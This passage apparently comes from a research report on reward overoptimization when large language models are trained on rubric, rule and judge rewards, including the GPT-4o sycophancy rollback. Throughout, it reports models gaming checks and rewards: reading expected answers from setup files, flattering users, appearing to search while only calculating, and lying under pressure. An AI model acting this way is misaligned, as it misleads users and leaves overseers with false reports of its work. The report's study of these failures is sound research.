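| Wang, Hao and colleagues | 4 billion | Past step 490 in the longest run | Rubric score without the bonus, and benchmarks | Clean score levels off or falls in six of eight settings |
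| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | 4 and 8 billion | 300 steps | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with physicians' criteria | Falls from 54.1 to 26.0 at 4 billion |
| *Rubric Dropout* | 1.7 to 8 billion | 600 steps, with some runs of two full passes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Peaks around step 200 to 240 at 8 billion, then falls |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 to 7 billion | 2,000 prompts, final scores only | GPT-4.1 | Unrepaired rubrics, final results only |

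## Rubric, rule-based and judge rewards in large released models

The largest policy in the rubric experiments had 32 billion parameters. Companies have used rules, rubrics and judges to train much larger models, and several have published accounts of how they did it. These accounts contain three kinds of statement:

1. The company used a judge's scores as part of the reward.
2. The finished model scored well on benchmarks or with users.
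3. The company measured quality repeatedly as optimization continued.

Only the third kind of statement tests the optimistic claim. As with the successive versions of Llama, a good final score doesn't show how quality would have changed if training had continued.

### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

The earliest of these accounts, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), concerns how chat models should respond to unsafe requests. OpenAI had found human preferences an unreliable guide. In one experiment, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu, Helyar and colleagues replaced such preferences with yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user".

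A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. Some of these probabilities are also multiplied together to estimate how likely the answer is to be an ideal refusal, a less good one or an unacceptable one. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\mathrm{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $R_{\mathrm{rm}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness, and each $\phi_i$ is one of the probabilities. The researchers fitted the weights $w_i$ to synthetic answers whose correct ranking they already knew.

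Suppose the reward model gives a harmful answer 2 points and a polite refusal 0. If the rules add 1.5 points for refusing and subtract 1.5 for complying, the refusal scores higher, 1.5 to 0.5. Because the probabilities can't exceed one, these two rules can't shift the gap by more than 3 points. If training produces a harmful answer that the reward model scores at 4, that answer scores higher than the refusal, 2.5 to 1.5, even though the rules still classify it correctly. Weights that work at the start of a run may therefore fail later.

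The grader also has to be capable. On 518 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, the smallest grader they tried judged 43.8% of the statements correctly, and the largest judged 93.6% correctly. The higher figure may be optimistic, because the researchers had tuned the grader's instructions on the same answers. None of those answers came from a policy trained to score well with the grader.

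Mu and colleagues' method achieved an F1 score, the harmonic mean of safety and usefulness, of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety preferences and 95.8 for training on helpfulness alone. Most of the advantage over human preferences came from refusing fewer harmless requests. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* adds that the method significantly improved the safety of the company's systems. The scores are good evidence about finished policies, but they don't show what would happen if training continued.

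### A judge that reads the safety rules

In December 2024 OpenAI introduced a method that gives the judge the written safety rules themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company used it for its o-series reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in the prompt and sample answers whose reasoning refers to them.
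3. Have a judge with access to the rules filter the answers.
4. Remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same judge's scores as a reward.

Using one judge to filter answers and assign reward is convenient, but an answer it wrongly approves can pass the filter and also earn reward. OpenAI reports that the finished o1 model was better than GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and that it reached the ceiling on many of the company's hardest safety tests. These results describe final quality, and o1 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its safety reward.

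A later paper provides a better comparison. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward behind GPT-5's safety training. One reward model scores an answer's helpfulness $h$ and another its safety $s$, both from 0 to 1, and the policy's reward is their product:

$$r = h\,s.$$

If the reward were the average instead, a helpful but dangerous answer ($h=1$, $s=0$) and a safe but useless one ($h=0$, $s=1$) would each score 0.5. With the product, both score 0, while a safe, partly helpful answer ($h=0.5$, $s=1$) scores 0.5. A policy therefore can't gain from exploiting errors in the helpfulness model unless its answer also gets a good safety score. But for ordinary safe answers, $s$ is already 1 and the reward is just $h$, so the product doesn't protect against a helpfulness model that overrates long or flattering answers.

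The researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with this method and one with ordinary refusal training. Both had the same architecture and the same amount of safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the model trained with the new method gave safer answers to requests with both harmless and harmful uses. On clearly malicious requests, its safe answers were more helpful than the other model's by over one point on a four-point scale.

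Part of that increase follows from the scale, which scores a blunt refusal 1 and a refusal with concrete, appropriate alternatives 3. The reward also favoured such alternatives. The experiment still shows that the method taught the intended behaviour, and human reviewers' results agreed. But the experiment compares two kinds of safety training at the end of training, not one reward at different lengths of optimization.

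### Kimi K2's critic

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. Moonshot used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable results. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, one copy of the model wrote several answers to a prompt, and another copy, the critic, compared them in pairs against a set of rubrics.

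The core rubrics covered clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. Two further rules were explicitly meant to prevent reward hacking. An answer could not begin by complimenting the user or the question, and it could not explain why it was a good answer. The second rule bans the kind of self-praise that policies learned in CHERRL and in the experiments by Rezaei's team.

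Moonshot also kept updating the critic during training. It trained the critic on verified results from the policy's latest answers to checkable tasks, hoping that better judgement on these tasks would carry over to subjective ones. This resembles reward refresh at Meta and Anthropic, except that the labels come from checkers instead of people. A checker can expose the mistake when the critic scores a wrong proof higher than a correct one, but not when it scores the worse of two poems higher.

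In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a little outside information prevented a collapse, but both the information and the quality test concerned mathematics, so the result doesn't show that the benefit extends to matters of taste.

Moonshot acknowledged a likely fault in its rubrics, which discouraged disclaimers and favoured a single clear answer. They could reward confidence where uncertainty was warranted, so the model might overstate its certainty. Updating the critic on mathematics problems would not obviously correct this, since a confident answer to such a problem is fine if it is right.

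In mid-July 2025, the finished model ranked fifth on Arena, ahead of every other open model, after more than 3,000 user votes. It also scored 85.0% on a judge-based test of creative writing. These results are consistent with the critic having worked, but Moonshot published no comparison with a fixed critic and no curve of writing quality against training steps. The company also limited answer length and mixed in high-quality examples during reinforcement learning, and either could have helped keep the policy's answers sensible.

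### DeepSeek-R1's step limit

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks when training its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. The company had found these reward models prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and it considered retraining them too resource-intensive and complicated. A related model, R1-Zero, trained on rule-based rewards alone for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

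Rules can't grade helpfulness, though, so DeepSeek used learned rewards for general questions. It trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. It trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. A language-model judge labelled the helpfulness data, but a conventional reward model gave the scores during training.

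The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek added the preference rewards only for the last 400 because, DeepSeek said, more steps with them "may lead to reward hacking". If each step still had 512 answers, as in the previous stage, the policy generated about 205,000 answers in those 400 steps, including answers to reasoning problems.

DeepSeek kept learned rewards out of its reasoning training and used them briefly elsewhere. It also used language-model evaluation to label preferences and select some of the training examples. Some later accounts wrongly describe this limited use as a complete ban. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), a commentary on Moonshot's method, states that DeepSeek avoided language-model evaluation at every stage because of reward hacking.

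DeepSeek also published a curve showing that as training with the helpfulness reward model continued, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. This is a statement of the third kind and goes against the strong form of the optimistic claim. Programming tests share few errors with a helpfulness reward model, so the decline is unlikely to come from a biased judge.

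It is less clear that the policy was exploiting the reward. Codeforces doesn't measure helpfulness, so a policy could become worse at programming while giving better answers to everyday questions. InstructGPT scored lower on several public tests even as people preferred its answers. DeepSeek interprets the decline as the policy learning to exploit biases in the reward model. A second run on the same prompts with a different reward would help distinguish hacking from ordinary forgetting. DeepSeek's description of the curve omits the size of the policy and whether the run included checkable rewards. If the run did include them, mixing rewards was not enough to prevent the decline.

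The released model's headline scores showed no sign of this problem. It reached 92.3% on Arena-Hard and the 96th percentile on Codeforces, and a week after its release it shared first place on Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking. DeepSeek had limited the preference reward because it thought the reward was unsafe to optimize, but a reader with only these scores might conclude that it was safe.

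### Later disclosures

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Moonshot extended its use of judges. The company used them for chat, coding, search and the creation of documents and other artifacts, often on top of a checkable reward. The judges scored qualities such as relevance, level of detail and visual appeal. To reduce reward hacking, Moonshot used several alternative rubrics suited to different contexts.

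Alternative rubrics can help with omissions, because one may contain a requirement that another lacks, but they help less with the judge's own errors. In describing the safeguard, Moonshot doesn't report how many rubrics it used or how a run with only one rubric performed.

DeepSeek, which had limited preference rewards to 400 steps for tasks that are hard to verify, has also moved towards using judges for them. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, reports that for these tasks in DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with a generative one, using rubric-guided data. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment rather than only giving a number.

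V4's final scores reveal little about how long that judge withstood optimization, because of how DeepSeek built the model. DeepSeek's model card explains that the company first trained separate experts in different fields, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then combined them into one model of up to 1.6 trillion parameters through on-policy distillation. In this method, the new model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities that an expert would give them, typically by minimizing

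$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{expert}}).$$

The judge's score doesn't appear in this formula, so the last stage doesn't optimize against the judge any further. That stage can still pass on bad behavior that an expert has already learned. DeepSeek could have stopped each expert at its best checkpoint, in which case the combined model would inherit each expert's best performance without showing what happened later in training.

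Some developers have reported failures. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) says that, in rare cases during training, the model tried to game its grading.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) measures reward hacking in a finished model with 375 billion parameters. The developers had it attempt 89 computer tasks eight times each, and an automatic checker passed 500 of the 712 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol read the full record of each attempt and judged that 24 of the 500 passes, or 4.8%, were reward hacking. In eight cases the model had read the expected answer in a setup file, and in five it had copied the fix from the project's public code. Counting all 24 as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%.

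This audit covers only one checkpoint, and it examines a benchmark rather than the reward used in training. But it shows that even a checkable result can be gamed, which matters for companies that rely on checkable rewards to keep a judge reliable. Repeating such an audit regularly during training would show whether the share of false passes grows.

### How a good model can come from a vulnerable judge

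A short training run may end before the judge's weaknesses matter. The curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, $d\,(a-b\log d)$, illustrates this for two hypothetical judges, both with $a=1$.

| Judge | Distance at which quality peaks | Gold score at distance 5 | Gold score at distance 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable ($b=0.30$) | 10 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| Robust ($b=0.20$) | 55 | 3.4 | 9.6 |

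At a distance of 5, both policies are much better than at the start and still improving. By 30, one policy has lost all of its gain, while the other's gain has almost tripled. A company that stops training at 5 will release a good model with either judge, and outsiders won't be able to tell from its benchmark scores which judge it used.

Early stopping has the same effect even when the company trains for longer, because the company releases the best checkpoint instead of the last. In a small example, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a policy on rubric scores for 50 steps. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass over the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. The paper evaluated the policy on 81 held-out prompts every five steps and reported step 25, the best of ten checkpoints. At that step, 30 answers had a perfect score, up from 21.

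The training score fell, so this was probably unstable training rather than overoptimization. But a reader who saw only the improvement from 21 to 30 would not know that training later went wrong. Choosing a checkpoint by the rubric score is also risky, because if the policy had been exploiting the judge, that score could have been highest when the answers were worst.

Combining a judge's rewards with checkable rewards can hide a weak judge. When the two rewards apply to different prompts, gains on one set can outweigh losses on the other. Suppose 80% of a company's benchmarks test mathematics and code, and the rest test writing. If mathematics and code scores rise by 10 points and writing scores fall by 5, the average still rises by 7 points.

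When both rewards apply to the same answer, the checkable one partly protects against tricks that exploit the judge. Suppose a correct program earns 1 point and the judge can add up to 0.5 for clear presentation. A trick that wins the full 0.5 but breaks the program lowers the total reward, so training discourages it. But if the trick leaves the program intact, as a flattering introduction would, the answer keeps its full point. The policy can then learn the trick, and tests of the program won't detect it.

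### Limits as part of the remedy

A developer could reasonably object that nobody deploys a judge without such limits. DeepSeek knew that its preference reward became unreliable with long use, so it used the reward only briefly, at the end of training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) interprets this timing as deliberate and argues that preference rewards were feasible only once the earlier stages had given the model a solid foundation in reasoning. On this view, the whole training recipe is what prevents overoptimization, so testing the judge alone for 10,000 steps would not show whether the recipe works.

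The objection refutes the view that judge rewards are useless. Several of the most capable open models were trained with recipes like this, and their developers evidently thought the judges were worth including. The objection also supports the weak form of the optimistic claim, since a company that stops training in time avoids most of the damage.

But the limits also restrict how much a model can improve. R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps, 26 times as long as DeepSeek allowed for preference rewards, and much of its improvement in mathematics depended on that length. If a judge is useful for only a few hundred steps, developers can't expect the same sustained progress in writing, advice or other work that has no answer key, contrary to the strong form of the claim. A step limit also works only if the developer knows where to set it, and OpenAI's release of a sycophantic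 GPT-4o update in 2025 suggests that even a leading company can miss the point at which quality starts to fall.

| Model | Policy | Length | Gold measure | Run without the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards | Undisclosed | PPO with 6,700 safety-related conversations, final scores | F1 score for safety and usefulness | Human safety preferences score 91.7, against 97.1 |
| o1 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, final scores | Safety benchmarks | Other finished models only |
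| GPT-5 and a smaller controlled pair | Undisclosed | Equal amounts of safety training in the controlled pair, final scores | A reasoning model and human reviewers | Refusal training, final results only |
| Kimi K2 | About 1 trillion | Undisclosed, final scores | Judge-based benchmarks and public votes | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | Preference rewards in the last 400 of 1,700 steps | Codeforces | Codeforces falls as the reward rises, policy size not given |

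## The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI attributed the problem largely to how it had combined its rewards, so the episode tests the view that combined rewards and fresh feedback keep overoptimization under control.

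### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on 24 April and finished the next day. It wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April that it had wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive, but the answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous". According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users saw ChatGPT praise almost any idea and even support delusions.

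By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), covers what the company knew before the release. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which try a new version on a small share of users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the favourable user trials, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

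*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers built many candidate versions of the update, and OpenAI tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety with users. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

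The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

### How added rewards can tip the balance

OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data, among other things.

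Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not describe that signal. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

The arithmetic is simple. If the total reward is a weighted sum of signals $r_i$ with weights $w_i$, training favours a candid answer $c$ over a flattering answer $f$ only when

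$$\sum_i w_i\,\big[r_i(c) - r_i(f)\big] > 0.$$

A new signal can make this sum negative even if the old signals and their weights stay the same. In an example with invented numbers, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid or a flattering answer.

| Signal, after weighting | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 1.0 | 0.5 |
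| Thumbs ratings | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Another new signal | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.7 | 1.8 |

With only one of the new signals, the candid answer still leads by 0.2 points. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.1.

Suppose also that the two answers are equally likely before training and that the KL coefficient is 0.1. The policy that maximizes the usual RLHF objective then flatters the user 0.7% of the time with the primary signal alone, 12% with one new signal added and 73% with both added. A developer who tested each new signal separately would see only a modest increase in flattery, and would see none without a test that measured it.

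The sycophancy probably had more than one cause. User ratings are the only new reward signal that OpenAI named, but changes to memory or data could also have encouraged flattery.

### What it counts against

The update used several rewards and recent feedback from real users, yet it still made one of the most widely used AI products more sycophantic. This is good evidence that combining rewards does not by itself make them safe.

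The episode is weaker evidence against the specific remedies, because a sum of rewards for different qualities isn't an ensemble, and OpenAI did not describe any reward refresh. But it does show a problem that refresh would not fix, because if users like being flattered, new ratings will contain the same bias as the old ones.

The user trials had this weakness too. They measured, in effect, whether people liked the answers, and training on thumbs ratings had already pushed the model toward answers people liked, so the trials were no more independent than public votes. OpenAI also used the trials to choose among candidates, which selected further for user approval.

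The episode tested overoptimization at the right scale, since GPT-4o was OpenAI's default chat model, but the public evidence has large gaps. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, the length of the training run or any gold score measured during it, and it published no comparison run without the thumbs ratings. Nobody outside the company can tell whether quality rose and then fell within the run.

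### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the policy overoptimized a proxy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as tailoring answers to human evaluators' quirks instead of making the answers better. A thumbs-up is only a rough sign that an answer helped, so a policy can learn to earn one without giving a better answer.

Another explanation is that OpenAI chose a bad reward and the policy optimized it as specified. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* blames the sycophancy on training with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's own teams reached a similar conclusion, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

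Checkpoints from the run should look different under these two explanations. If the policy overoptimized a proxy that was useful at first, early checkpoints should be better than the starting model and later ones worse. If the reward favoured flattery from the outset, sycophancy should grow from the first updates. The two-answer example with all three signals follows the second pattern, since the flattering answer has the higher reward throughout and there is no peak at which to stop. A real reward covers many kinds of answer, so a run could show the first pattern on some prompts and the second on others.

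The public evidence somewhat favors the explanation that the reward was badly chosen. Users preferred HH in the trials, so the thumbs signal seems to have predicted their approval fairly well. But approval in the moment is a poor measure of what a good adviser should say, so a better estimate of it, from a larger reward model or an ensemble, would not have helped.

A third explanation is that release testing was inadequate. OpenAI had listed sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid but had no release test for it, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out. The missing test explains why the update reached the public, but not why training made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's account supports both a failure in training and a failure in testing.

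### Reversed within days

An optimist can fairly reply that OpenAI found the fault and rolled back the update within days. No reward is perfect, but a company that watches its product closely can withdraw a bad version before it does much damage. On this view, the rollback is evidence that the overall process works, even though one reward failed.

The reply holds for the extreme version of the problem, since OpenAI acted within three days of completing the rollout. But it acted only after the public had in effect tested the update, and the fault was unusually easy to notice. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential".

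The rollback left a milder form of sycophancy in place. OpenAI went back to a late-March update known internally as GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company's leaders had already received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

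The two reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. HH was available for less than a week, so it can't account for most of the harm they describe, and the speed of its rollback is an incomplete measure of success. The cases don't show which part of training was responsible.

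### What OpenAI changed

In its May post, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers and let some users try certain updates early. In April it had said it would change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

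According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as part of the reward in training GPT-5. This targets sycophancy more directly than adjusting the weight on user ratings, but it creates another proxy that a policy can learn to satisfy.

In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users than with the latest GPT-4o. A change that large is unlikely to be due to a few unusual test prompts. However, the baseline was the GPT-4o of that summer, not the update OpenAI had withdrawn, and OpenAI did not say how independent the measurements were of the score used as a reward.

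The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises a related worry that penalizing visible sycophancy teaches a model to flatter in ways people don't notice. It still considers subtler flattery a large short-term improvement. Checking for such flattery would require a measure not used in training, such as whether people make better decisions after the conversation.

OpenAI updated the default model again in October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that 65% to 80% fewer answers fell short of the company's desired behaviour in conversations with people in distress.

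The commercial incentive to give agreeable answers remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

### Sycophancy in later models

Measurements from three companies' models show no general pattern of sycophancy falling steadily from one model to the next, as it should have if developers had learned to control it. The GPT-5 figures below come from OpenAI's offline test of replies to fixed conversations. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports how often the model gives in when a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini models. Lower is better in every row, but the scales are not comparable.

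| Developer | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 0.145 | GPT-5: 0.052, or 0.040 for the reasoning version |
| xAI | Grok 4: 0.07 | Grok 4.1: 0.23, or 0.19 with reasoning |
| Google | Gemini 2.0: 1.43 | Gemini 2.5: 1.83; Gemini 3.0: 1.48 |

The Gemini scores rose and then returned to about where they had started. The rise was small but statistically clear, and concentrated in certain categories and model variants.

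Grok 4.1 is the closest parallel to the GPT-4o update. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes using reasoning models as reward models to train style, personality and helpfulness. In blind comparisons, users preferred the new model to the previous one 64.78% of the time. Its two versions took first and second place on LMArena, where Grok 4 had ranked 33rd. Yet its sycophancy rate was roughly three times Grok 4's. On a test of whether models lie under pressure, the rate of dishonest answers rose from 43% to 49% with reasoning and to 46% without.

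xAI doesn't explain the increase, which happened even though it had also trained the model to be less sycophantic and says that training helped. The figures don't prove that the new judges caused the increase, because two finished models can differ in many ways. xAI also reported fewer factual errors on requests for information. Still, anyone looking only at user preferences would have missed the increase in sycophancy, just as OpenAI missed GPT-4o's in April.

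*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared a broader range of models and found that every one gave more considerations for a user's view than against it. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024, sycophancy has risen only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant.

Simple tests may now be too easy to detect the sycophancy that remains. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), recent models showed no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, question type and prompting method. But on ten personal dilemmas in which the writer was at fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 still accepted the writer's framing half the time under ordinary prompting. Ten prompts are too few to establish a rate, but the contrast suggests that models have learned to resist factual errors sooner than one-sided accounts.

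Measurements from real use are rarer. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's reasoning models. Answers that encouraged harmful emotional dependence rose from 12.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4. Both rates are low, and a single model's rate can vary a good deal from week to week, but the rise does not suggest that the problem was solved in 2025.

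### Goblins and calculators

OpenAI later gave a clearer account of a reward that caused an unwanted habit in released models. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

The mentions of goblins came from a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality wrote 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but produced 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. OpenAI compared outputs for the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

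OpenAI had applied this reward only when training the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI then used some of the model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. In March 2026, the company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and also had the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to Codex, its coding agent.

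The goblin habit is stronger evidence of reward hacking than the GPT-4o episode, because OpenAI identified the flawed reward and showed which words it favoured. It resembles the "galactic" stories in Baldo and colleagues' experiment, but it appeared in a leading product. It is not strong evidence of overoptimization, since an occasional goblin hardly lowers the quality of an answer and OpenAI published no quality curve. But the habit lasted for months and across several releases, which weakens the optimistic argument based on GPT-4o's quick rollback. An equally subtle but harmful habit might have lasted as long.

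OpenAI researchers have described one other behavior as reward hacking. Starting with GPT-5.1, models used the web browser as a calculator while acting as though they had run a search. Williams and colleagues don't identify the reward responsible. The behavior appeared in 11.0 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4.

The same researchers tested a way to catch such habits before release. They had the new model write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model, then used automatic graders to look for known and new faults. The method would have revealed the calculator habit before launch if it had been applied to GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, it predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, about a twentieth of the real figure, mainly because the test environment did not match the live product. The 20 categories include reinforcing delusions and encouraging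 dependence but not ordinary flattery, so catching another update like HH would depend on the search for new faults.
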